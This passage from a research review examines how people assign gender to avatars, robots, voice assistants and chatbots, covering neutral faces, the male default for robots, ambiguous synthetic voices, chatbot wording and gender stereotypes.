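A mixture like this always scores between the male and female versions, or level with one of them. If an ambiguous avatar scores higher or lower than both, and the difference is not just chance, it must be affecting people in some other way. This gives a rough test for experiments that compare all three versions. The test assumes that people who see a woman in an ambiguous face react as they would to a clearly female one, which may not be quite true.

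### Building a neutral face

A more direct approach is to create many faces, ask people to rate them, and keep the ones that seem neutral. *It's a long way to neutrality* (Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues, 2023) did this with computer-generated faces for hypothetical virtual agents. In each of three online tests, 30 participants rated the gender and age of nine faces.

The validated set has three masculine, three feminine and three neutral faces. Reina and colleagues report that participants rated each face separately for masculinity, femininity and neutrality, and that the faces differed significantly on all three. The faces lack the hair, make-up and clothing that designers often use to mark gender, but people can still use the brows, eyes and jaw to judge it.

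Asking about neutrality directly avoids a problem with a single scale, where a middle score can stand for several different perceptions. But a significant difference between groups of faces shows only that the neutral faces looked more neutral than the masculine and feminine ones, not that they looked neutral in absolute terms. Parlangeli and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to make a face that people perceive as completely neutral.

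Thirty raters are also too few to place a face precisely in the middle, though they are enough to distinguish a clearly male face from a clearly female one. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, as in the split group above, the average from 30 people would be uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. Choosing the most neutral face from several makes this worse, because its score is probably due partly to luck and the next group of people will probably see it as a little less neutral. Researchers can deal with this by retesting the chosen face on new participants before using it in an experiment.

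Parlangeli and colleagues then picked one male, one female and one neutral face and showed them to 83 people, who rated each face's personality and how willing and pleased they would be to interact with an agent that had it. Participants were less likely to describe the neutral face in stereotypically feminine terms, but they accepted and liked it less than the male face on every measure, and less than the female face on some.

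Where the neutral face scored below both of the others, the explanation cannot be that some people saw a man and others saw a woman. Uncertainty about its gender may have made the face less appealing. But with only one face of each kind, people may also have disliked something else about it, such as its expression or proportions. Its apparent age may have mattered too, because the nine faces differed significantly in how old they looked. The later study by Reina and colleagues used all nine faces and found no significant effect of avatar gender on liking, so the dislike may have been specific to the neutral face that Parlangeli and colleagues chose.

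### Earlier androgynous agents

Researchers tested androgynous characters well before companies began to worry about the gender of their chatbots. Much of this work was in education, where a character that students see as neither a boy nor a girl might appeal to the whole class.

*The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs* (Silvervarg, Raukola and colleagues, 2012) compared female, male and visually androgynous versions of a character in a mathematics game. (ECAs are embodied conversational agents, which have a visible body or face and can hold a conversation.) The character was a "teachable agent", which students instruct in order to learn the subject themselves, and students in the game could also chat with it about other things. They verbally abused the androgynous version less than the female one but more than the male one.

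This result is promising for anyone who wants to protect a character from the abuse that female agents attract. But the androgynous version fell between the other two, which we would also expect if some students saw a girl, others saw a boy, and both groups treated the character accordingly. Very few students asked the androgynous character whether it was a boy or a girl, perhaps because they did not care or had already decided.

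By contrast, *The Effect of the Visual Gender of an Embodied Agent* (Kim, Silvervarg and colleagues, 2013) found that students were more positive about an androgynous agent than about gendered ones. The cross-cultural experiment involved 208 students in their early teens. If the androgynous agent scored higher than both the male and the female version, the result can't be explained by some students seeing a boy and others seeing a girl. The students liked either the androgyny itself or something else about how the character looked.

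The results of the Swedish and cross-cultural studies therefore differ from those of the Italian one, in which people liked the neutral face less. The studies also differed in the participants' ages and the characters' purpose. A teenager teaching mathematics to a cartoon-like character may not mind being unsure of its gender, while an adult judging a realistic face with no other information might find the same uncertainty unpleasant. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment described here varied these conditions one at a time.

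In *Gender Stereotypes in Virtual Agents*, Nag and Yalçın (2020) developed male, female and androgynous agents through repeated rounds of design. They kept the visual differences small so that people would be less likely to prefer one version for reasons unrelated to gender, such as a nicer face or better clothes. They then tested whether people applied stereotypes about traits and roles to the agents. The stereotypes had less influence than earlier work had suggested, and they proposed that androgynous agents could be a middle ground between the male and female ones.

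However, an average rating in the middle can result from very different perceptions. Some participants may have seen an androgynous person and judged the agent without using either stereotype, while others may have seen a man or a woman and applied the matching stereotype. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record which gender each participant perceived in the agent and compare the trait ratings within each group. If the people who called the androgynous agent a woman rated it much like the female version, its androgyny would have made little difference to them.

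## How robots without gender markers come to be seen as male

Most robots lack the hair, make-up and clothes that mark an on-screen character as a woman or a man, and many have little more than a pair of cameras for a face. Many people call such robots neutral, but the others call them male far more often than female. Widder reviewed 46 studies published up to 2018 and concluded that people perceive robots as male by default. This male default, the tendency to call a figure male when nothing marks it as female, could come from the robots' bodies, from an association between technology and men, or from a general habit unrelated to machines.

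### Ratings of 251 humanoid robots

ABOT (short for "anthropomorphic robot") is a database of pictures of 251 real robots, each with a score from 0 to 100 for how human it looks. For *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022), Perugia, Guidi and colleagues asked 153 people to rate the robots' age, masculinity, femininity and gender neutrality. All the raters were Italian, according to ROBO-GAP, the website that carries the data. Each person rated 50 or 51 robots, using 7-point scales for gender, and each robot received ratings from at least 25 people.

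*How feminist do robots need to be?* (TU Eindhoven, 2022) reports that people saw the vast majority of the robots as neutral or masculine, few as feminine and none as androgynous. The more human a robot looked, the less neutral people found it, and robots with a perceived gender were more often masculine. Legs, torsos and similar body parts were associated with masculinity, and surface features such as hair, eyelashes and clothing with femininity. Erica, a conversational robot with long hair and red lips, received one of the highest femininity scores. Topio, a table-tennis robot with arms, legs and a plastic six-pack, scored at the masculine end.

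The average scores are very reliable, with coefficients from .896 for neutrality to .954 for femininity, where 1 would be perfect. But an average over many people can be stable even when individuals disagree. A standard formula estimates the agreement between two single raters from the reliability R of an average over n raters:

R / (n − (n − 1) × R)

With about 30 raters per robot, agreement works out to roughly .41 for femininity, .31 for masculinity and .22 for neutrality, so people agreed much more about which robots looked feminine than about which looked neutral.

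These ratings describe the robots that companies and laboratories had built by 2022, so they combine a bias in design with any bias in perception. If engineers mostly build broad-shouldered robots, people who rate them accurately will call most of them masculine. A robot with legs also usually has arms and a torso, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes to the ratings.

Furhat projects an animated face onto a mask, so users can change the robot's face without changing its hardware. *Gender Revealed* (Perugia, Rossi and Rossi, 2021) evaluated how gendered Furhat's predefined faces are. Experimenters need these ratings because a predefined face may carry gender cues they did not intend.

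### Fifteen grey robots

In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023) tried to remove obvious gender cues by choosing 15 ABOT robots without haircuts, make-up or similar markers, turning the pictures grey and white, and deleting the logos. 82 people rated how each robot looked on a scale from 0 (male) to 100 (female). Half were German speakers, mostly students, and half spoke only English.

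| Human-likeness | ABOT score | Average gender rating | Robots significantly on the male side of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6–11 | 47.8 | 2 of 5 |
| Medium | 22–25 | 44.5 | 3 of 5 |
| High | 47–51 | 34.4 | 5 of 5 |

All three groups of robots differed significantly from one another, and no robot was significantly on the female side. The participants' general tendency to see human qualities in technology did not predict how male they found the robots.

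An average of 34 is a mild lean towards male rather than a firm judgement. The standard deviation of 12.6 suggests that many participants shared this lean. If a third of them had answered 0 and the rest 50, the average would have been about the same, but the standard deviation would have been about 24.

Roesler and colleagues expected German speakers to see the robots as more male because the German word for robot is grammatically masculine. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = .081). With 41 people in each, the study could have missed a small difference, but human-likeness clearly mattered much more than language.

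The results mostly agree with the Italian ratings. Robots that looked more male on the new scale had scored higher on masculinity in ROBO-GAP, with a correlation of −.84 (negative because low numbers meant male). Ratings on the new scale were unrelated to femininity scores, so the scale distinguished male-looking robots from neutral ones but did little to identify female-looking ones. Several robots rated as male on the new scale had been rated as neutral in Italy, perhaps because the Italian raters had a separate scale for neutrality.

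The Italian participants saw the robot eNuvo as feminine, while Roesler's participants saw it as male. The Italian participants viewed it in its original metallic pink, so colour may have outweighed body shape, although the two studies also used different raters and questions.

### What people name a robot

Roesler and colleagues then tested whether the word for a robot affects its perceived gender. In German, the word for "machine" is feminine, "automaton" is masculine and "system" is neuter. The researchers showed the same four robots to 111 German participants. A third of the participants read about "the robotic machine", a third about "the robotic automaton" and a third about "the robotic system". Two of the robots were industrial arms and two looked slightly more human. Both earlier sets of raters had found all four neutral. Participants named each robot before rating it on the scale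 from male to female.

The wording made no significant difference to the ratings, which averaged 42 with the feminine word and 44 with each of the others. All three averages are on the male side, even though the researchers had picked these robots for their neutrality. The names varied more. Each group gave 148 of them, and the published percentages work out as follows:

| Grammatical gender of the word | Functional names | Nicknames | Male names | Female names |
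|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 49% | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| Masculine | 36% | 36% | 24% | 5% |
| Neuter | 62% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

The neuter word led to significantly more functional names, such as "helper" and "power arm", than the masculine word did. The masculine word led to about twice as many male names as the neuter one, but the overall difference in male names was not quite significant (p = .055). The feminine word did not lead to more female names, and that group gave only four.

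The tests counted every name as a separate observation, although each participant gave four. Someone who gives one robot a male name is probably more likely to give the next one a male name too, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. A neuter word may help keep a robot seeming gender-neutral, but the study doesn't show that a feminine word would make it seem female.

An earlier experiment by the same group found a similar mix of neutrality and male default. The 119 participants, all German speakers, read descriptions of industrial, service and social work, chose robots for each and named them. Functional names were the most common in all three settings, at 60 percent in industry, 51 percent in service and 38 percent in social work. Among human names, male ones outnumbered female ones by 17 to 3 percent in industry, 18 to 5 percent in service and 28 to 9 percent in social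 work. The researchers had predicted mostly female names for social work, because people associate care with women, but participants chose male names more often there too.

In *What's in a name?*, Ladwig and Ferstl found an even stronger preference. The 40 participants, who were told they were taking part in a marketing survey, overwhelmingly chose male names for humanoid robots.

Asking people to name a robot avoids mentioning gender, so those who see none can give a neutral name such as "liftbot". But others may borrow a male name from a film without thinking of the robot as male.

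### Robots that do not look human

The male default also extends to some machines with no human shape. In *Exploring Human's Gender Perception and Bias toward Non-Humanoid Robots* (Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez, 2023), 150 people saw videos and photographs of a commercial drone and two four-legged robots, Spot and Mini-Cheetah. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), Spot averaged 3.95, the drone 3.61 and Mini-Cheetah 3.1. The differences between the machines were modest (partial eta squared = .054), and the paper gives two conflicting p-values for the comparison between Spot and the drone.

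People rated Mini-Cheetah as more feminine than Spot, but its average rating was still almost exactly neutral. When people gave it a human name, they most often chose one that suits either sex. By contrast, 68 percent of the human names for Spot were male and 10 percent were female. About 15 percent of the names for the two robots came from films, books and other media.

The ratings may overstate how much gender people saw. Before answering the question about gender, participants rated each robot on stereotypically male and female adjectives and judged its suitability for jobs such as miner and nurse, so they could easily have guessed what the study was about. In a pilot with 30 people, some joked about the direct question or brushed it off, which suggests they had not been thinking about the robot's gender.

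Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, compared a humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one. They showed each of 99 students a video of a robot talking to a student about its abilities and college football. Some saw Nao, a small humanoid, and the others saw PeopleBot, a taller machine with cameras, a shelf and grippers. Both robots had the same script and voice. More students called Nao male than called PeopleBot male, but about the same share called each robot female.

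Human-likeness increased only the "male" answers, so the increase presumably came from people who would otherwise have given the robot no gender. If human-likeness simply made people more willing to assign a gender, "female" answers should have risen too.

### Masculine bodies

The simplest explanation for the male default is that robots' bodies look like men's. In support of this, legs and torsos were associated with masculinity in the ABOT ratings, and Roesler's most human-like robots all looked male. Grassini and Guidi (2026) varied the bodies of social robots and found that people considered robots with masculine physical features more suitable for traditionally male tasks.

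Body shape can also make a robot without gender markers look feminine rather than male. In *Designing Robot Identity*, the robot without clothes was meant to be neutral, but the 93 participants found it about as feminine as the same robot in feminine clothes. Some said this was because it was slimmer than the dressed versions or had curves.

But body shape alone cannot explain all the findings. The robot arms in Roesler's second study had no shoulders or hips, yet people gave the four robots in that study about four times as many male names as female ones. A drone has no human proportions to read as masculine. Nao is under 60 centimetres tall, and Crowell and colleagues thought students might have seen it as a toy, so people probably didn't call it male because it looked powerful.

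### Technology and men

People may also associate robots with men because they associate technology with men. Men still do most of the work of developing machines, and people connect physical strength and computing power with masculinity. Roesler and colleagues cite research in which English speakers pictured technicians, engineers and computer scientists as men, even though most English job titles have no grammatical gender.

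A good way to test this would be to ask about robots that nobody has built. *Design a robot that is able to…*, a paper on how children imagine robots, warns that earlier research on children's stereotypes asked them to judge existing robots, whose designs may have biased the answers. Asking children to imagine their own robot removes that direct influence, although most of them have probably seen robots in cartoons and toy shops.

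Roesler's participants rated the least human-like robots close to neutral and the most human-like ones clearly male. The association between men and technology does not easily explain this pattern. If people thought of men because a robot is a machine, an industrial arm should look at least as male as a humanoid, which is less obviously a machine.

The names in the group's earlier experiment fit this explanation better. The ratio of male to female names was almost seven to one in industry and about three to one in social work. However, people mostly chose machine-like robots for industry and human-like ones for social work, so the difference could come from the robot's appearance or from the job.

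### Male as the unmarked case

People may also see robots as male out of a general habit of taking any figure to be male until something marks it as female. If so, they should do the same with things that have neither a masculine body nor any connection to technology.

Wardle, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory faces are more likely to be perceived as male than female*, tested this with face pareidolia, which is seeing a face in an object such as a potato or a suitcase. In their main experiment, 800 people each rated the faces in some of 256 photographs as male, female or neutral, which gave 100 ratings per photograph. Of the ratings that were not neutral, 81.4 percent were male. The average rating was on the male side for 90 percent of the photographs, and 80 percent of the participants gave more male than female answers.

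"Male" was not the most common answer, though. The researchers coded male as 1, female as −1 and neutral as 0, and the overall average was 0.28. If s is the share of answers that were not neutral, then

s × (0.814 − 0.186) = 0.28

so s is about 0.45. Roughly 55 percent of all answers were therefore neutral, 36 percent male and 8 percent female. This is much like the pattern in the robot names, where most people assigned no gender and the rest strongly favoured male.

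Even fewer people may assign a gender when they aren't given genders to choose from. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, people described the faces they found in patterned images. They described 17 percent of the faces as male and 3 percent as female, and gave no gender for the other 80 percent, though they gave almost every face an age.

Wardle and colleagues also checked whether the objects seemed male. One group rated only the objects' names, and another rated photographs of similar objects in which nobody saw a face. Neither set of ratings leaned significantly towards male or female. The bias remained when the researchers turned the pictures grey, and measures of how curved or angular the pictures were explained little of it. So the face made people think of a male, which rules out an explanation based purely on technology, at least for these objects.

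In *Children perceive illusory faces in objects as male more often than female*, Wardle, Ewing and colleagues (2023) tested 412 people aged 4 to 80 and found that both children and adults tended to see illusory faces as male, whatever their own gender. Young children are still learning to tell men's faces from women's, so the bias does not seem to depend on that skill. But four-year-olds have already heard many stories with male heroes, so the result does not show that the bias is inborn.

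The tendency to see faces as male also seems to persist when people have just seen a woman. In *Gender perception of pareidolia faces in emergency department patients*, a 2025 paper, patients judged faces in objects immediately after seeing a female doctor, and over 80 percent of the genders they assigned were male. The study had no comparison group who had seen a male doctor, so it cannot show whether the doctor's gender had some smaller effect.

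An experiment with a virtual baby provides similar evidence for a human-looking figure. *Study on virtual babies shows gender stereotypes can influence emotional perceptions* (Dolan, 2023) describes how Victor Araujo and colleagues showed 148 people short videos of a computer-generated baby reacting to toys. One group read a girl's name for the baby, another read a boy's name, and a third got no name. Most people in the third group thought the baby was a boy, although none of its visible features suggested this.

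Men also saw more emotion in the baby with a boy's name and in the unnamed baby. They apparently treated a baby without a name much as they treated a boy.

According to Araujo, parents mark girls with dresses, earrings and pink, so people take a baby without these things for a boy. The same reasoning could apply to robots. In the ABOT ratings, robots looked feminine when their designers had added features such as eyelashes or clothes, while a body with arms and legs was enough to make them look masculine. A general habit of assuming that a person is a man could also explain why human-likeness makes robots look more male, since a humanoid brings a person to mind and an industrial arm may not.

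It isn't clear why people tend to assume that a robot without gender markers is male. Wardle and colleagues suggest that people may think of a man whenever they think of an unspecified person, perhaps because of how we talk about people. Alternatively, the assumption may be specific to faces, so that people see two eyes and a mouth as male unless long hair or eyelashes suggest otherwise. A robot arm with a man's name but no face fits the first explanation better, although a name doesn't directly measure what someone sees.

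A tendency to answer "male" when in doubt does not fully explain the default either. When Wardle and colleagues ran the same task with equal blends of men's and women's faces, 57.7 percent of the gendered answers were female. In *Male or Female?*, by contrast, participants placed two thirds of a set of partly morphed human faces on the male side of the scale, perhaps because the original women's faces were not distinctively feminine. The point at which people are equally likely to judge a human face male or female thus seems to depend heavily on which faces researchers use. Faces in objects have given much more consistent results, and a robot with two cameras and a slot for a mouth resembles those more than it resembles a blended photograph.

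## How voice, name, wording and job assign a gender

Most avatars and robots speak or write, have a name and do a particular job. Any of these can suggest a man or a woman when the face or body does not.

The categorisation curve for faces is steepest at its midpoint, so these extra cues should matter most for ambiguous designs. For example, if a woman's name adds 1 to k(x − c), the part of the formula that describes the face, and k = 6 and c = 0, "female" answers rise from 50 to 73 percent for an evenly mixed face but only from 95 to 98 percent for a clearly feminine one (x = 0.5). The 1 is invented, and names may not simply add to faces like this, but the pattern matches what Weißflog and Grigoryan found for occupations and behaviour.

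Huart and colleagues (2005), cited by Mooshammer and Etzrodt, found that names influence the gender people see in ambiguous faces. Researchers testing another cue therefore choose names carefully. Mooshammer and Etzrodt, for example, called their voice assistant Kim, a unisex name in German.

### Pitch and resonance

Listeners judge the gender of a voice mainly by its pitch and resonance. Pitch, or fundamental frequency, is the number of times the vocal folds vibrate each second. It averages 100 to 120 hertz in men and 200 to 220 hertz in women. Resonance comes from the throat and mouth, which strengthen certain frequencies, called formants, in each vowel. Formants are lower in men because their vocal tracts are longer on average. Women's formants are only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as high as men's, a much smaller difference than for pitch.

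Sound designers usually shift pitch in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. Each semitone raises the frequency by 5.946 percent, so 12 of them double it, for example from 110 to 220 hertz. Halfway between these two voices, at six semitones, the pitch is

110 × 1.05946⁶ ≈ 156 hertz

This falls inside the range of 145 to 165 hertz in which listeners find human voices relatively ambiguous.

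Changing a voice's gender convincingly requires shifting its formants as well as its pitch. If a designer raises a man's voice to 156 hertz and leaves its formants alone, listeners get one ambiguous cue and one male cue. Men's and women's formants overlap, but researchers have not established an ambiguous range for them as they have for pitch. Average pitch also varies, since older women often have lower voices than younger women and the pitch of German- and English-speaking women has fallen over time.

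### What listeners hear in "genderless" voices

The makers of Q asked 4,500 people to rate their "genderless" voice on a five-point scale. According to two of its producers, half of the listeners rated it as ambiguous, and the rest were split equally between hearing a man and hearing a woman.

Other voices designed to sound ambiguous have been heard that way less often. Mooshammer and Etzrodt adjusted the pitch and formants of a single synthetic voice to make male, female and ambiguous versions of Kim, which they pretested. In the experiment, 343 German speakers each heard one version. The ambiguous voice averaged 2.82 on a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female), but only 20 percent of its listeners chose the midpoint.

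In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, Längle, Schlögl and colleagues (2024) played people recordings of an assistant answering shopping requests in German. Of the people who heard the non-binary voice, 40 called it non-binary, 105 male and 16 female. By contrast, 79 of 81 people recognised the female voice and 71 of 76 recognised the male one.

| Voice | Listeners | Male | Female | Neither or ambiguous |
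|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4,500 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ambiguous voice of Kim | 113 | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Non-binary shopping assistant | 161 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Pepper robot with an ambiguous voice | 50 | 64% | 6% or less | 30% |

The last row comes from an experiment, described by Mooshammer and Etzrodt, in which Bryant and colleagues (2020) varied the robot's pitch but ignored its formants. Ignoring the formants may be one reason so many people heard a male voice.

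The rows are not fully comparable because the answer options differed. On Kim's five-point scale, more than half of the listeners chose "rather male" or "rather female", and only a quarter chose either end. Given three labels instead, some of the listeners who chose a "rather" option might have called the voice non-binary. The midpoint of Kim's scale meant both "neither" and "I cannot judge", so the 20 percent who chose it may include people who heard no ambiguity.

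*New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender*, a summary of a 2024 conference paper, reports that listeners tended to rate Quinn, a voice Apple added to Siri as a gender-neutral option, as more female-sounding. This differs from the male default that the table might suggest for voices as well as robots. Whether people hear an ambiguous voice as more male or more female probably depends on the particular voice, and perhaps on which assistants they already know.

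Older listeners heard Kim's ambiguous voice as slightly more female than younger listeners did, but the listeners' own gender made no difference.

### Ambiguous voices on robots

Changing a robot's voice is much easier than rebuilding its body. Torre and colleagues (2023), in *Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?*, used online videos to test whether an ambiguous voice could counteract other gender cues, such as a robot's appearance and tasks. According to De Cet (2026), in *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, they found that such a voice can make people gender a robot less, even one with stereotypically masculine or feminine traits.

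In *Sketching Robots*, De Cet, Sturdee and colleagues (2025) had people draw the robot they imagined behind a voice. In a follow-up, people built physical models instead. Ambiguous voices led to fewer explicit mentions of gender and to robots with a less clearly gendered form, though some of the male default remained. The researchers see promise in such voices even for robots in stereotyped roles, such as security guards and secretaries.

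Drawing has an advantage over a questionnaire because people can leave gender out without choosing an option such as "neither". But drawings are harder to interpret, since someone who imagines a man may sketch a box with two eyes because it is easy to draw.

### Assistants that make mistakes

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang tested how people behave towards an ambiguous voice. The 21 women and 19 men in the analysis each used a smart speaker to order shopping from six assistants with names such as Galaxy and Dot. A hidden experimenter controlled the speaker. Each assistant confused two words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower", and then either apologised or offered a $10 credit. Every participant heard a feminine, a masculine and an ambiguous voice, each once with the apology and once with the credit.

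The ambiguous voice was a man's voice raised by two semitones. In a pilot with 16 people, it averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale, not significantly different from the midpoint of 3, but in the main experiment it leaned masculine. Its pitch may have been too low. If the original voice was at 120 hertz, two semitones would raise it only to about 135 hertz, below the ambiguous range. A pilot that small could easily miss a moderate lean, especially when the researchers picked the most neutral of several candidates.

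Participants rated the feminine voice as warmer than the ambiguous one, by 4.03 to 3.79 (partial eta squared = .094 for the effect of voice on warmth), and as more competent than the masculine one, by 4.00 to 3.83 (partial eta squared = .086). The researchers had predicted that people would find the feminine voice warmer but the masculine voice more competent. The voice did not significantly affect how satisfied participants were with the assistant's handling of its mistake.

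Men smiled, laughed or otherwise reacted without words about twice as often to the assistant's feminine voice as to its masculine one, averaging 1.08 and 0.53 reactions per session. The difference was largest when the assistant apologised. Men also interrupted during 19.8 percent of the errors, compared with 9.6 percent for women, but they did so regardless of the voice.

Mahmood and Huang conclude that an ambiguous voice could reduce bias. The evidence is weak because it rests partly on finding no significant difference between men's reactions to the ambiguous voice and to the other two. With only 19 men, the experiment could have missed such a difference. People may also have reacted less socially to the ambiguous voice because it sounded robotic.

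### Chatbots that only write

People assign a gender even to chatbots without a face or voice. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, cite a 2023 paper by Wong and Kim, who found that people were more likely to perceive ChatGPT as male than as female. This perception depended partly on the abilities and social roles that ChatGPT displayed. De Cet reports that Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar result, with users overwhelmingly seeing chatbots without explicit gender cues as male.

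Fadaei and colleagues tested how much wording alone affects the gender people perceive in an AI. In October 2026, they had 1,060 American adults chat with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Each person had five three-minute conversations with one model. Before each conversation, the model received a hidden instruction to come across as a certain gender, ranging from "very masculine" to "very feminine", with no explanation of how to do so. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and afterwards they rated it on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine).

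The ratings followed the instructions but were less extreme. When the model was told to be "neither masculine nor feminine", its average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of 3. The averages formed an S-shaped curve like the one for faces. Its balance point was also slightly towards the feminine side, so a chatbot had to write in a slightly feminine way to seem balanced.

A lean of 0.27 points is small, and much weaker than "overwhelmingly male" suggests. But the experiments tested different things. Fadaei and colleagues told the model to avoid both genders, so their middle condition does not show how people see a chatbot without that instruction. Their participants knew from the start that they would judge gender, which probably made them look for cues they would otherwise have ignored.

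The explanations participants had to give for each rating suggest what they noticed. Models given feminine instructions wrote longer messages, used interjections such as "aww" and called people "sweetie" or "darling". Models given masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct messages, which some people found logical and others rude. Some participants distrusted their own reasoning, including one who treated an interest in football as a sign of masculinity and then pointed out that she had watched a game the day before.

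Women rated the "neither" version as slightly more masculine than men did (p = .047). Mahmood and Huang found that women also rated voices as more masculine than men did, averaging 3.45 compared with 3.17 on a scale where higher numbers meant more masculine. Kim's listeners showed no such difference, so the difference may depend on the voice or the text.

In some languages, a single word can assign a gender. Japanese has many words for "I" that differ in the gender, age and formality they suggest. Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024), in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, showed 201 people in Japan ten short, silent videos of a chat with ChatGPT. The conversation was nearly the same each time, but ChatGPT used a different word for "I". The researchers told participants only that they were watching "the AI".

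Most people called ChatGPT masculine when it used *boku* or *ore*, which are mostly men's words, and feminine when it used *atashi*. Compared with the neutral *watashi* written with a Chinese character, the effect size w (the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of answers) was 1.55 for *atashi* and 3.10 for *boku*. Values above 0.5 count as large. Even writing *watashi* in phonetic script made ChatGPT seem more feminine (w = 0.36).

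The largest of these chi-squared values exaggerate the effect. Chi-squared divides by the number of answers expected from the neutral version, and few people had called that version masculine, so even a small rise in "masculine" answers produces a very large value. The participants also saw all ten versions in a row, which would have drawn their attention to the one word that changed.

The neutral version showed no male default, so the tendency to see chatbots as male is not universal. Participants mostly called it ambiguous or genderless, and many called it feminine. Fujii and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's politeness may have fitted a stereotype of feminine modesty. About 60 percent of the participants were women, which may also have contributed.

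### The job

People associate jobs with voices from an early age. Mooshammer and Etzrodt describe an experiment in which children raised their voices when asked to talk like a nurse or a beautician and lowered them for a builder or a mechanic. People could therefore assign a gender to a machine based on its job before it speaks. De Cet cites Aşkın and colleagues, who found that people assigned a gender to an otherwise neutral robot when it did stereotypically male or female tasks.

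Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023), in *How Can I Help You?*, studied chatbots with no gender cues. They described customers seeking help on a bank's or a shop's website and asked participants to rate the most appropriate gender for the chatbot from 1 (male) to 5 (female). Some requests were stereotypically male, such as advice on savings, and others stereotypically female, such as help with a beauty device.

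In the first study, 102 French speakers judged all nine situations. Their answers averaged 2.67 for the male situations and 3.42 for the female ones. This design made the comparison rather obvious, so in the second study each of 271 people judged only one situation. The gap shrank, with averages of 2.84 and 3.23 (partial eta squared = .07 for the effect of the situation). The customer's gender made no difference, although only 69 percent of participants remembered it.

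The situation mattered more to people who scored higher on hostile sexism, meaning open antipathy towards women and a fear that they will take power from men. In the second study's model, the gap between female and male situations is

2 × (0.17 + 0.09 × h)

where h is how far a person's hostile sexism lies above or below the average. The standard deviation was 1.14 points on a six-point scale. Someone one standard deviation above the average would thus have a gap of about 0.55, compared with 0.13 for someone one standard deviation below. Benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need protection, did not have this effect.

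These answers are about which gender suits a chatbot, not which gender people see in it. Pinelli and colleagues also asked participants to answer for the customer rather than for themselves, so some may have reported a stereotype they thought other people held.

Experiments that measured perceived gender directly have found weaker effects. In Mahmood and Huang's pilot, the same voices gave advice on a car, defined a recession and told a patient that the doctor was coming. The kind of task did not significantly change the gender people heard, although a sample of 16 could have revealed only a large effect. Mooshammer and Etzrodt had Kim talk about aeroplanes, penguins or love, and the topic did not significantly change the perceived gender of the ambiguous voice either (p = .361).

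Participants who personally regarded Kim's topic as feminine heard the voice as more female (eta squared = .12). Mooshammer and Etzrodt take this as evidence that context influences what people hear. But participants rated the topic after listening, so hearing the voice as more female could have made the topic seem more feminine.

In Fadaei and colleagues' text chats, people found a model with masculine instructions most masculine when they discussed sport with it and least masculine when they discussed relationships. Topic made less difference when the instructions were feminine. A job or topic therefore seems to influence perceived gender somewhat but not determine it. This fits the earlier robot-naming experiment, in which people preferred male names even for social work.

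### When cues disagree

A machine's gender cues often conflict, and no single cue always determines which gender people assign. Images can change how people hear a voice. Listeners rated Siri's Quinn voice as more female when a woman's portrait was on the screen, although the portrait was irrelevant to the task. The topic can also weaken the impression made by a clearly male or female voice. Nass and Brave (2005) found that male voices seemed less masculine, and female voices less feminine, when they talked about products associated with the other gender.

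Sometimes one detail outweighs all the other gender cues. A participant in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother".

Being a machine may weaken all of these cues. Alexa has a woman's name and, by default, a woman's voice, but in a study by Fortunati and colleagues (2022), 20 percent of participants described it as neutral or as something other than male, female or neutral. Half of them talked about Alexa without gendered language.

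Mixed cues may also make people uncomfortable. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024), the largest investigation of this, reports five preregistered experiments with 3,684 participants. People rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. The ambiguous voices made listeners uneasy, which lowered their opinion of the product. Unfamiliarity explained the effect best, so it might fade as people hear such voices more often.

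Kim's ambiguous voice also scored lower on traits such as competence and assertiveness, averaging 2.97 compared with 3.21 for the male voice and 3.25 for the female voice. Only the difference from the female voice was significant. If the ambiguous voice really does score below both, the explanation can't be that some listeners heard a man and others heard a woman, because that would put its average between the other two.

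Unease about an ambiguous voice, which leaves people unsure of the gender, differs somewhat from unease about clear cues that contradict each other, such as a deep male voice coming from a woman's face. The product experiments tested only ambiguous voices. Removing gender cues may be safer than mixing them. De Cet cites research by Otterbacher and colleagues in which robots without obvious gender cues did not provoke the eerie feeling that people often get from machines that look almost human.

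## Whether perceived gender brings stereotypes with it

People may call a robot "she" without expecting it to be gentle or bad at maths. Experiments conflict on whether perceived gender leads to stereotypes. In 2012, two psychologists changed a robot's hair and lips and found that people judged its character differently. Three researchers who compared masculine, feminine and neutral faces in 2026 found no such difference.

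### Two robot heads

Much of the later research builds on *(S)he's Got the Look* (2012), an experiment by Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel. Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot* describes how they asked 30 male and 30 female students to evaluate future technologies. The students looked at pictures of two robot heads, identical except that the feminine one had longer hair than the masculine one and slightly curved lips instead of straight ones. They then rated how well 24 traits described each robot. Twelve concerned agency, such as "assertive" and "dominant".

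Participants rated the short-haired robot as more agentic and better suited to stereotypically male tasks, and the long-haired robot as more communal and better suited to stereotypically female tasks, according to the abstract quoted in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012). A manipulation check confirmed that they saw the genders the experimenters intended. The experiment therefore links hair length to perceived gender and then to stereotyped judgements, which many later experiments do not do.

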